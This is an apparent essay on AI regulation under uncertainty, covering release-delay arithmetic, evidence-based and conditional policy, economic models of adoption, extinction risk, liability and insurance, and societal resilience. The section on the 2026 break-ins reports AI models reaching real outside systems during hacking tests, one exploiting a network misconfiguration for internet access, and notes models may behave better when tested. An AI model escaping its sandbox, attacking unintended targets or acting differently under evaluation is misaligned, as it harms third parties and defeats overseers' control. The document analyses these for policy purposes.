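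This argument does not assume an unusual fear of disaster. Sunstein points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. A government that shared this attitude would wait if the odds were below 3.2%.

The result does depend on learning something during the year. Here are the same two choices at 5%, with two variations:

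| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 110 | −300 | 89.5 |
| Wait, and learn which it is | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 100 | −300 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, but repair weak systems before release | 100 | −100 | 90 |

If the government learns nothing during the year, it faces the same decision at the end of it, with a smaller possible benefit. Waiting is then worse than immediate release whenever the odds make the model worth releasing at all. Imperfect tests can still make the delay worthwhile. At these odds, they have to catch about 63% of dangerous models, assuming they never flag a safe one. A delay can also be worthwhile if nothing is learned about the model but defenders use the time to reduce the damage, as in the last row. But here it is only slightly better than immediate release, and it would be worse if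 the repairs were slow.

The answer also changes if a release can be undone. If the government could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to keep the loss to 50, releasing now would be worth 102 and waiting would be a mistake. So the example favours delay mainly when errors can't be corrected in time, and Thierer's advice is sound otherwise.

He would also say that people learn more about a model by using it than by holding it back. That is often true of ordinary products, but it depends on the danger. Lorica discusses a proposal to have the public use each new model for three to nine months before its developer may use it for internal research. He doubts this would help, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. If he is right, such a delay might belong in the third row of the table.

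Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 5% because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from past crashes, or a poker player works out the odds from the deck. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude, so some fall below 3.2% and others far above it. They add that restricting liberty does harm that this kind of calculation leaves out, particularly when the restriction rests on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

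This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a policy from the arithmetic, and the economists' more elaborate models have the same problem. But another of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinctions helps the case for waiting. They call a risk *speculative* if it may really be zero and research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, a speculative risk. If they are right that research can settle the question, time for research is valuable.

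### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from very large AI models. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of rules until researchers understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that the more firmly a policy commits a government, the better the evidence for it should be.

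*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is biased, and that waiting for more won't necessarily correct the bias. One reason is that companies hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so researchers study them less. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect the warnings. A craft with a 10% chance of failing on each flight has a 39% chance of completing nine in a row.

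They also distrust the motives of some people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies made the same request for years to delay regulation. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI or data companies that the article didn't disclose, and a later note mentioned only that "several" had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. A government can do real damage by banning something on weak evidence.

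More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because many of these produce the missing evidence. Their list of fifteen goals includes registering frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found nine of the fifteen fully in place in the European Union, but only one in Britain and one at the federal level in the United States, namely a government institute that studies AI.

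The two sides are closer on this point than they seem. By the middle of 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were also calling for testing before release, monitoring afterwards, more public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor count reducing uncertainty among the main goals of AI policy. The two sides still disagree, mostly about substantive rules and how long a government should wait for evidence before it restricts a model.

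Critics also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and his co-authors answer that if reports about AI lead to stricter laws, it will be because people found the reports persuasive. That is a reasonable answer for democratic lawmaking, but it is less reassuring if an official can use a company's reports against it without a vote, or if alarming incidents get more attention than years of safe use.

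### Conditional rules

A *conditional rule* sets out in advance what will happen if a stated event occurs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading if prices move by a set amount. They hardly affect trading on a normal day, and nobody has to debate them during a panic.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, a commitment might require that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer already have safeguards that stop users from getting such help and security that stops anyone from stealing the weights. Developers whose models lack this ability would not need these protections, so people who disagree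 about when or whether models will gain it can still agree on the rule.

Sunstein similarly suggests that, under weak precaution, the response should grow with the evidence of harm. Weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence a restriction. The seventeen researchers also wanted a blueprint of policy responses to different conditions. Casper and his co-authors find this too vague to use, and it does need specific conditions before it can serve as a rule.

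The conditions that trigger safeguards are difficult to name because test results can be ambiguous. Anthropic already had its own conditional policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. A developer in a hurry might have read the same results the other way. A conditional rule therefore needs to specify the burden of proof. Developers have a reason to test well if the safeguards apply unless tests rule the ability out, but a reason not to look very hard if the safeguards apply only once somebody proves it.

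The trigger can also come too late. A rule that takes effect only when a model shows a dangerous skill in public does little for open-weight models. The tests need to come before release, and perhaps also before the developer uses a model to help build its successor, as required by one proposal that Lorica finds more practical. Models might also behave better in tests than in use. Narayanan and Kapoor see such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, but until developers can do this reliably, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

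### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models entered real computer systems that they were not supposed to reach. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported a similar case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Google had confirmed others. In September, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, as Lorica recounts, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

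So it is no longer speculation that a model might break into an outsider's computers without its developer intending it. Four companies were involved, which makes it hard to blame one careless laboratory. The incidents also count against another claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. These models did their damage before release or outside normal use, so a rule covering only products on sale might not have applied to them.

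However, none of these reports describes harm close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that American bills commonly use to define a catastrophe. The testers had also asked the models to attack something. A model that attacks the wrong target during a hacking exercise is dangerous, but it hasn't formed its own plan to seize power. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, though it did find that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

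A false belief about being in a simulation may not fully explain such behavior. In a separate incident in July, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project. The AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this didn't make the attacks less frequent, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute reported that the original incident caused no harm and that newer models attacked less often.

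These incidents should raise someone's estimate of a catastrophe only to the extent that they are more likely if AI is heading for one. Careless testing would produce some break-ins either way. Suppose they are twice as likely if the next model is catastrophically dangerous as they are if it isn't. Someone who put the danger at 2% should then raise it to about 4%, which in the earlier example is enough to change the decision from release to delay. Someone who started at 0.1% would only reach 0.2% and would still release. Two reasonable people can therefore accept the same reports and still disagree about a pause.

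They have less reason to disagree about securing the tests themselves. Rules that require developers to isolate models during dangerous tests and watch for unauthorised activity are no longer purely precautionary, because they now respond to incidents that have happened. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, supports such rules and would also require companies to report serious incidents, though he cautions that publishing every detail could help attackers. But the public learned of most of these break-ins because the companies chose to disclose or confirm them. Outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended uneventfully, so they can't work out how often a model escapes.

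## Economic models of delay, risk and liability

Economists have studied larger versions of the hypothetical choice between releasing an AI model now and waiting a year. They ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a dangerous technology, how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify, and whether liability for accidents makes companies careful enough. Their models show which numbers matter most, but they can't settle what a government should do about AI, because each depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

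### How fast to adopt a technology that could go wrong

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will strike at an unpredictable date, after which the technology will do damage wherever people use it. Some sectors can then switch back, but others are stuck. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it.

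In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns whether a technology is flawed by waiting to see if it causes a disaster. They start with a 20% chance of a flaw, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and assume that a flawed technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%.

A sector should switch once the gain this year is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck:

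αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current chance of a flaw, λ is the yearly rate at which a flawed technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the lasting loss if it can't, which equals the output the old technology would have produced minus the value of being stuck with the new one. That value is negative when the damage δ exceeds α. Dividing by ρ − g converts a stream of future output into its value today, where ρ is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate.

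Acemoglu and Lensman let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output, give each sector an even chance of being stuck, and discount the future at 4% a year. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their rule then gives these shares of sectors using the new one:

| Years without a disaster | Chance of a hidden flaw | Share if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Share if it improves 3.8% a year |
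|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up as the suspicion that it is dangerous fades. The government in the model has no special fear of risk and waits only because some mistakes are permanent.

In the table, the better technology surprisingly spreads more slowly after the first few decades. This is because a sector that gets stuck with the technology suffers damage every year afterwards, and the damage grows as the technology improves. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that starts at $1 is equivalent to losing about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Waiting a year forgoes only that year's gain. Faster improvement therefore makes a permanent mistake much worse but adds far less to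 the loss from delay.

This result depends heavily on the discount rate and the size of the damage. The $500 is so large because 3.8% is only just below the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% and everything else in the formula unchanged, the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. Acemoglu and Lensman do prove that, when damages are large, faster improvement slows adoption from some date onwards, but every sector may already have switched by then. The result also reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, because people would then want to keep using the technology even after a disaster. The result might therefore apply to an AI that helps design viruses, but not to one that gives mediocre financial advice.

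Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge another weak point in their model, which assumes that society learns just as fast when nobody uses the technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) reports in its literature review that the economist Joshua Gans found that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. Gans's result is a mathematical version of Thierer's argument for trial and error.

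Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how much a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The company in their model is keener than society to press ahead, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If even this company goes slower than the cap, it has probably seen bad news or is waiting for some, and society has no reason to hurry it. If it wants to go faster, the cap stops it. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case. But the cap depends on the accuracy of the regulator's own estimates, and the best policy for the worst case can sacrifice benefits in ordinary cases. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology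 Regulation* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about experiments, recommending a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota.

### When limits work better than a tax

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the damage they ignore would correct this, but the right tax differs from sector to sector. If the government charges every sector the same tax, all companies adopt later, but in the same order.

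A uniform tax can lead sectors to adopt AI in the wrong order. Suppose a social network can profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, while a hospital that harms its patients loses them and gets sued. The social network has less to lose, so it adopts first under any uniform tax, although society might want it to adopt last. A better policy is to ban the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some limit of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone, provided that the companies ignore part of the damage they cause. A uniform tax can be enough if the companies that would harm society most also have the most to lose.

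They compare such limits to the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on high-risk uses. The comparison works well for hiring software or systems that run power plants, but less well for a frontier model that can hack, because a criminal can use the model whatever sector its honest customers work in. The government would have to limit such a model's capabilities instead of the sectors where it is used, and the proof doesn't cover capability limits.

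### How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

In Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster the economy survives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that might make everyone much richer or kill them all. The answer depends on how much good the extra money would do, which Jones represents with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

Here *c* is a person's consumption, death counts as zero, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. The number γ is *risk aversion*, which determines how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can never rise above ū.

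Jones first asks how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. People should keep it running as long as

value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 for Americans today, who value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, and it rises as they get richer. With γ = 1, it rises so slowly that the AI should run for 40 years, making people 55 times richer but with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the AI should run for only four and a half years, making people 57% richer with a 4% chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the right side falls to 5 and people should switch the AI off immediately for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

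A second version of the model avoids the need for a yearly figure. Society either adopts the AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, or carries on growing at 2% a year without it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
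| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% cutoff for infinite consumption is low because even infinite wealth would add little to the value of life. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, life today has a value of 6, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. If the alternative were to stay at today's living standards forever, a 1-in-7 chance of extinction (about 14%) would cancel out the gain. Ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the cutoff to about 7%.

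Longer lives are worth so much more because there is no such ceiling on them. Jones assumes AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At his discount rate, this increases the value of a person's future from the equivalent of 50 years to 67. A 25% chance of losing 67 years cancels the gain, so the cutoffs are about 25 to 30% even for people who care little about extra money.

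Jones later cited a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ = 2, these estimates are too high to justify AI for growth alone, but far below the cutoff if AI also doubles life expectancy. So two people who agree about the danger and the value of money can still disagree about AI because only one of them expects it to cure cancer and heart disease.

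Caring more about future generations can make people more or less cautious. When Jones discounts the future much less, the γ = 2 cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, but with longer lives it rises to 91%. Few people would act on the 91% figure. It results from Jones's choice of a discount rate at which a world of longer lives is worth more than ten times as much as the present one, so almost any risk is worth taking to reach it.

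### Objections to the gamble

In this model, society must either adopt the AI now or never have it. Accepting a 29% risk may be better than never having AI, but if ten years of research could cut the risk to 5%, waiting would make more sense. Jones concedes that delay may be optimal until safety work stops helping. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some of its cases. The cutoffs are therefore the most risk that society should accept, and it should accept less whenever it can reasonably reduce the risk.

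Jones also treats the death of a tenth of the population as being as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover, so they would want lower cutoffs. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that counting only consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good once AI can do most work.

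Other economists doubt that slowing down is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whom Gan cites, argue that faster progress can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. For example, if people can already make deadly viruses and better vaccines are ten years away, developing the vaccines in five would halve the time at risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises this literature for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it might not, the extinction risk to compare with Jones's cutoffs is lower.

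The highest acceptable risk also differs from person to person. Extra money does more for the poor, so in Jones's model a poor person should accept a higher risk of extinction than a rich one. But extinction would kill both, and a government that permits the risk also accepts it on behalf of people in other countries.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual output per head of $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

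How much a country should spend depends on whether the spending works. Jones assumes, as a baseline, that the risk of extinction in the next ten years is 1%, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, even if nobody cares about future generations. He also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1%, or $850 per American per year.

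In the other third, however, the best amount was usually nothing. As an approximation, a country should spend money only if

effectiveness × years available × value of the avoidable risk > 1

In the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the spending is five times less effective, the result falls to 0.6, and the country should not spend the money. Nobody knows how effective safety spending is, so Jones's average is only as reliable as the range he guessed. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that people who expect extinction put less weight on the future, which gives them less reason to pay to prevent it.

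The same unknown appears in another form in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026). In Gan's example, a regulator wants to keep the monthly danger from a frontier lab below about 1% but can't delay the lab by more than a year, or a rival will overtake it. Without better safety methods, the most advanced model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes about 17 months in all. The lab has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes longer than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the danger and delay limits.

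A delay has large benefits if it is productive enough. Under one of Gan's policies, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have had over five years. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The time must also be used for safety work. Existing models remain in use during a pause and can still cause a disaster, so a longer pause in which nobody learns anything increases the risk from those models.

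### Liability or safety rules

So far, the government has had to decide how much risk to allow. It could instead let companies decide and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine which approach is better:

- *Knowledge*. If companies understand their risks better than the government does, liability lets them use that knowledge. AI developers usually know their own models best.
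- *Ability to pay*. A company that can't pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it.
- *The chance of escaping a lawsuit*. Victims may be unable to trace the harm, for example if a terrorist used an open-weight model and left no record of which one.
- *Administrative costs*. Courts are needed only after an accident, while inspectors have to be paid every year.

Shavell thought the law of his day mostly followed this logic. It left ordinary accidents to the courts and put direct limits on serious hazards to health and the environment.

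*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares the level of care that is best for society with the level a company chooses under liability. Let *x* be the amount the company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the company's assets and *q* the chance that victims sue. The best level for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. The company minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, because it pays only if victims sue and can't lose more than it owns.

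Suppose a company with $50 billion could cause an accident costing $1,000 billion, and that spending $1 billion on care would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. Even if the victims are certain to sue, the company and society have very different reasons to take care (in billions of dollars):

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | 1,000 | 50 |
| Expected loss without care | 10 | 0.5 |
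| Expected loss with care | 5 | 0.25 |
| Gain from care | 5 | 0.25 |
| Cost of care | 1 | 1 |

Spending $1 billion on care would gain society $5 billion but save the company only $0.25 billion, so liability alone doesn't give the company enough reason to spend it. Courts can't fix this by awarding higher damages after the accident, because the company couldn't pay them. The company would need assets of more than $200 billion before the spending saved it money, or $400 billion if the victims had only an even chance of bringing a successful case.

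A safety rule could require the company to spend the $1 billion, but regulators may not know which companies are dangerous. Suppose there are nine others whose accidents would cost only $100 billion each. Spending $1 billion on care at each of these would save society only $0.5 billion. A rule for all ten companies would cost $10 billion and save $9.5 billion, so a regulator who can't tell them apart should not impose it, and the dangerous company goes uncontrolled. If a test costing $100 million per company could identify the dangerous one, the regulator could require care only there, and society would come out $3 billion ahead after paying for the tests and the care. This is a good reason to test frontier models even before anyone has decided what rules they should follow.

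Shavell concludes that it is usually best to combine a modest safety rule for all companies with liability, because liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the rule requires. But he finds that liability adds nothing if the companies have too little to lose. In the example, all ten companies stand to lose the same $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit affects the most dangerous company no more than the others.

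### Compulsory insurance

Governments make drivers buy insurance partly because many couldn't pay for a bad crash. Insurers might also make AI companies more careful by inspecting them, charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. But insurance can also encourage carelessness, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds examples of both. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little in order to win customers or have helped customers comply only on paper. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and he doesn't think the market will solve the problem on its own.

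He proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) that covers a few major developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since that would only move money between parts of the same company.

The cover would have to be very large to change the $50 billion company's decision. Suppose an insurer would pay for another $20 billion of harm on top of the company's own $50 billion. Care would then save the company and the insurer only $0.35 billion between them, well short of the $1 billion it costs. A mutual could do better where one company's safety research helps the others. If five such companies shared a $1 billion research programme that halved the risk for all of them, they would save $1.25 billion between them, even without the extra cover. Trout gives the benefit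 to rivals as one reason why companies do too little safety research.

If the law requires insurance before a model is released, an insurer that can refuse cover decides who may release one, much as a licensing authority would. The insurer may be an improvement on such an authority, because it loses money if it is too lenient. But its losses stop at the limit of the policy, and a disaster could cost far more.

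### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, he wants courts to make it pay punitive damages on top of compensation. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because afterwards it might be bankrupt. In a Noema essay, Weil considers an AI that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer, which then has no financial reason to care whether the AI might have killed even more. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that his formula aims to make developers expect to pay about as much in damages as they expect to cause in harm.

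Without care, the $50 billion company would cause $10 billion of expected harm. Suppose its carelessness also creates a 25% chance of a small accident, and that $1 billion of care would halve this chance as well. If a court charged $40 billion for the small accident, the company's expected payment would equal the expected harm. Care would then save the company $5 billion, the same as it saves society, and the company could afford the fine.

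If the chance of a small accident is only 2%, this no longer works, because the court would have to charge $500 billion, which the company doesn't have. Even if the company lost all its assets in every such case, care would save it only $0.5 billion, plus the original $0.25 billion. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with catastrophes that come without warning. He also concedes, in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. His answer is to make damages highest for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

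The break-ins of 2026 are obvious candidates for near misses. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it would have been. Regulators don't know either of these things, and a judge hearing two opposing expert witnesses is unlikely to know better.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives, because liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases, depending on how large the harm is compared with the benefits. By February 2026, Weil wanted developers to pay for harm even when they weren't negligent, and to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous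 abilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). If developers had to buy that insurance before release, even this liability system would include a form of prior control.

### The numbers that decide the answers

In all these models, harm that nobody can undo or pay for is a reason to act in advance. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Shavell's, this holds even if the government is not risk-averse. In both, companies that bear only part of the harm take too little care, and Jones says much the same about AI labs. None of this supports a permanent ban regardless of the risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy eventually adopts the technology everywhere if no disaster occurs, and Jones would accept some danger even at the highest risk aversion he considers.

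The models differ in which unknown number matters most. In the model of adoption speed, it is the size of the lasting damage relative to what the technology produces. In Jones's gamble, when γ is 2 or more, it is how much longer people would live, and in his safety budget it is how much risk each dollar removes. Gan's answer depends on almost the same thing, the productivity of safety research. For liability, it is the worst plausible harm relative to what the company could pay. This ratio may be the easiest to estimate, because a company's accounts list its assets and a regulator needs only a rough idea of the harm to see that $50 billion won't cover it.

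All these models also assume that a government carries out the best policy once it knows what that is. Shavell's regulator lacks information, but it doesn't take three years to approve an application, keep a restriction after the danger has passed or favour companies that donate to the president's campaign. If real governments do these things, the models make control look better than it is.

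## Controlling developers or preparing society

Most of the economists' models are about how to restrain whoever builds or adopts a dangerous technology. A government can also make the likely victims less vulnerable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the first approach *capability-modifying*, because it changes which AI capabilities exist or who can get them, and the second *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building sea walls. The paper cites an OECD estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

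They split the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the attempt does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the rest: *avoidance* makes the dangerous use rarer, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does. Applied to two kinds of attack, the scheme might look like this:

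| Stage | Cyberattack on a hospital | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Development or spread | The developer keeps the model's weights private | The developer leaves virology out of the training data |
| Dangerous use (avoidance) | Police forces cooperate to catch foreign hackers | DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders |
| Initial harm (defence) | The hospital installs security updates promptly | Nurses and bus drivers wear respirators |
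| Wider effects (remedy) | Backup systems keep the wards running | Factories switch to making a new vaccine |

*Nonproliferation*, or preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, belongs in the first row. The other rows depend on a society's resilience. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Britain did this for pedestrian deaths, with measures such as speed limits and safety campaigns. But societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

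### The argument for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan want resilience to be the main defence against the misuse of AI. In the Knight Institute reply to Thompson, they first argue that rivals, especially governments, can match a frontier model within months. The methods for making a model are widely known, and AI has nothing like the enriched uranium that made nuclear nonproliferation enforceable.

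Control at the source can also fail suddenly. If thieves publish a model's weights, the model is available to every attacker that day. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could cause instability. A country that had relied on keeping the capability scarce would then face well-equipped attackers while its hospitals were still badly protected. Defences at the targets fail more gradually. A hospital that neglects its software updates doesn't make the next one easier to break into, unless both depend on the same flawed program.

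These defences also work whatever the source of the attack. A hospital with up-to-date software and tested backups is safer both from attackers using a stolen AI model and from a teenager hacking without AI.

Another reason to start with the targets is that harmful requests to a model often look like innocent ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or from someone writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. A safeguard inside the model will therefore either block honest marketing or miss the fraud, whereas a spam filter or a browser warning acts on the fraud itself.

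Their main historical example is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have been finding flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They mostly helped defenders, who knew their own systems better than attackers did. The comparison with AI is incomplete, though, because a fuzzer doesn't usually turn the flaws it finds into working attacks, which is where Mythos Preview showed its clearest advantage.

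### How quickly a capability spreads

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that head start was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

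The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance.

Capabilities spread partly because they get cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computation needed for a given level of ability is falling. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

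capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training method. Models in the same family share a method, so comparing the large and small members of three families gave a *k* of about 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore improved models as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

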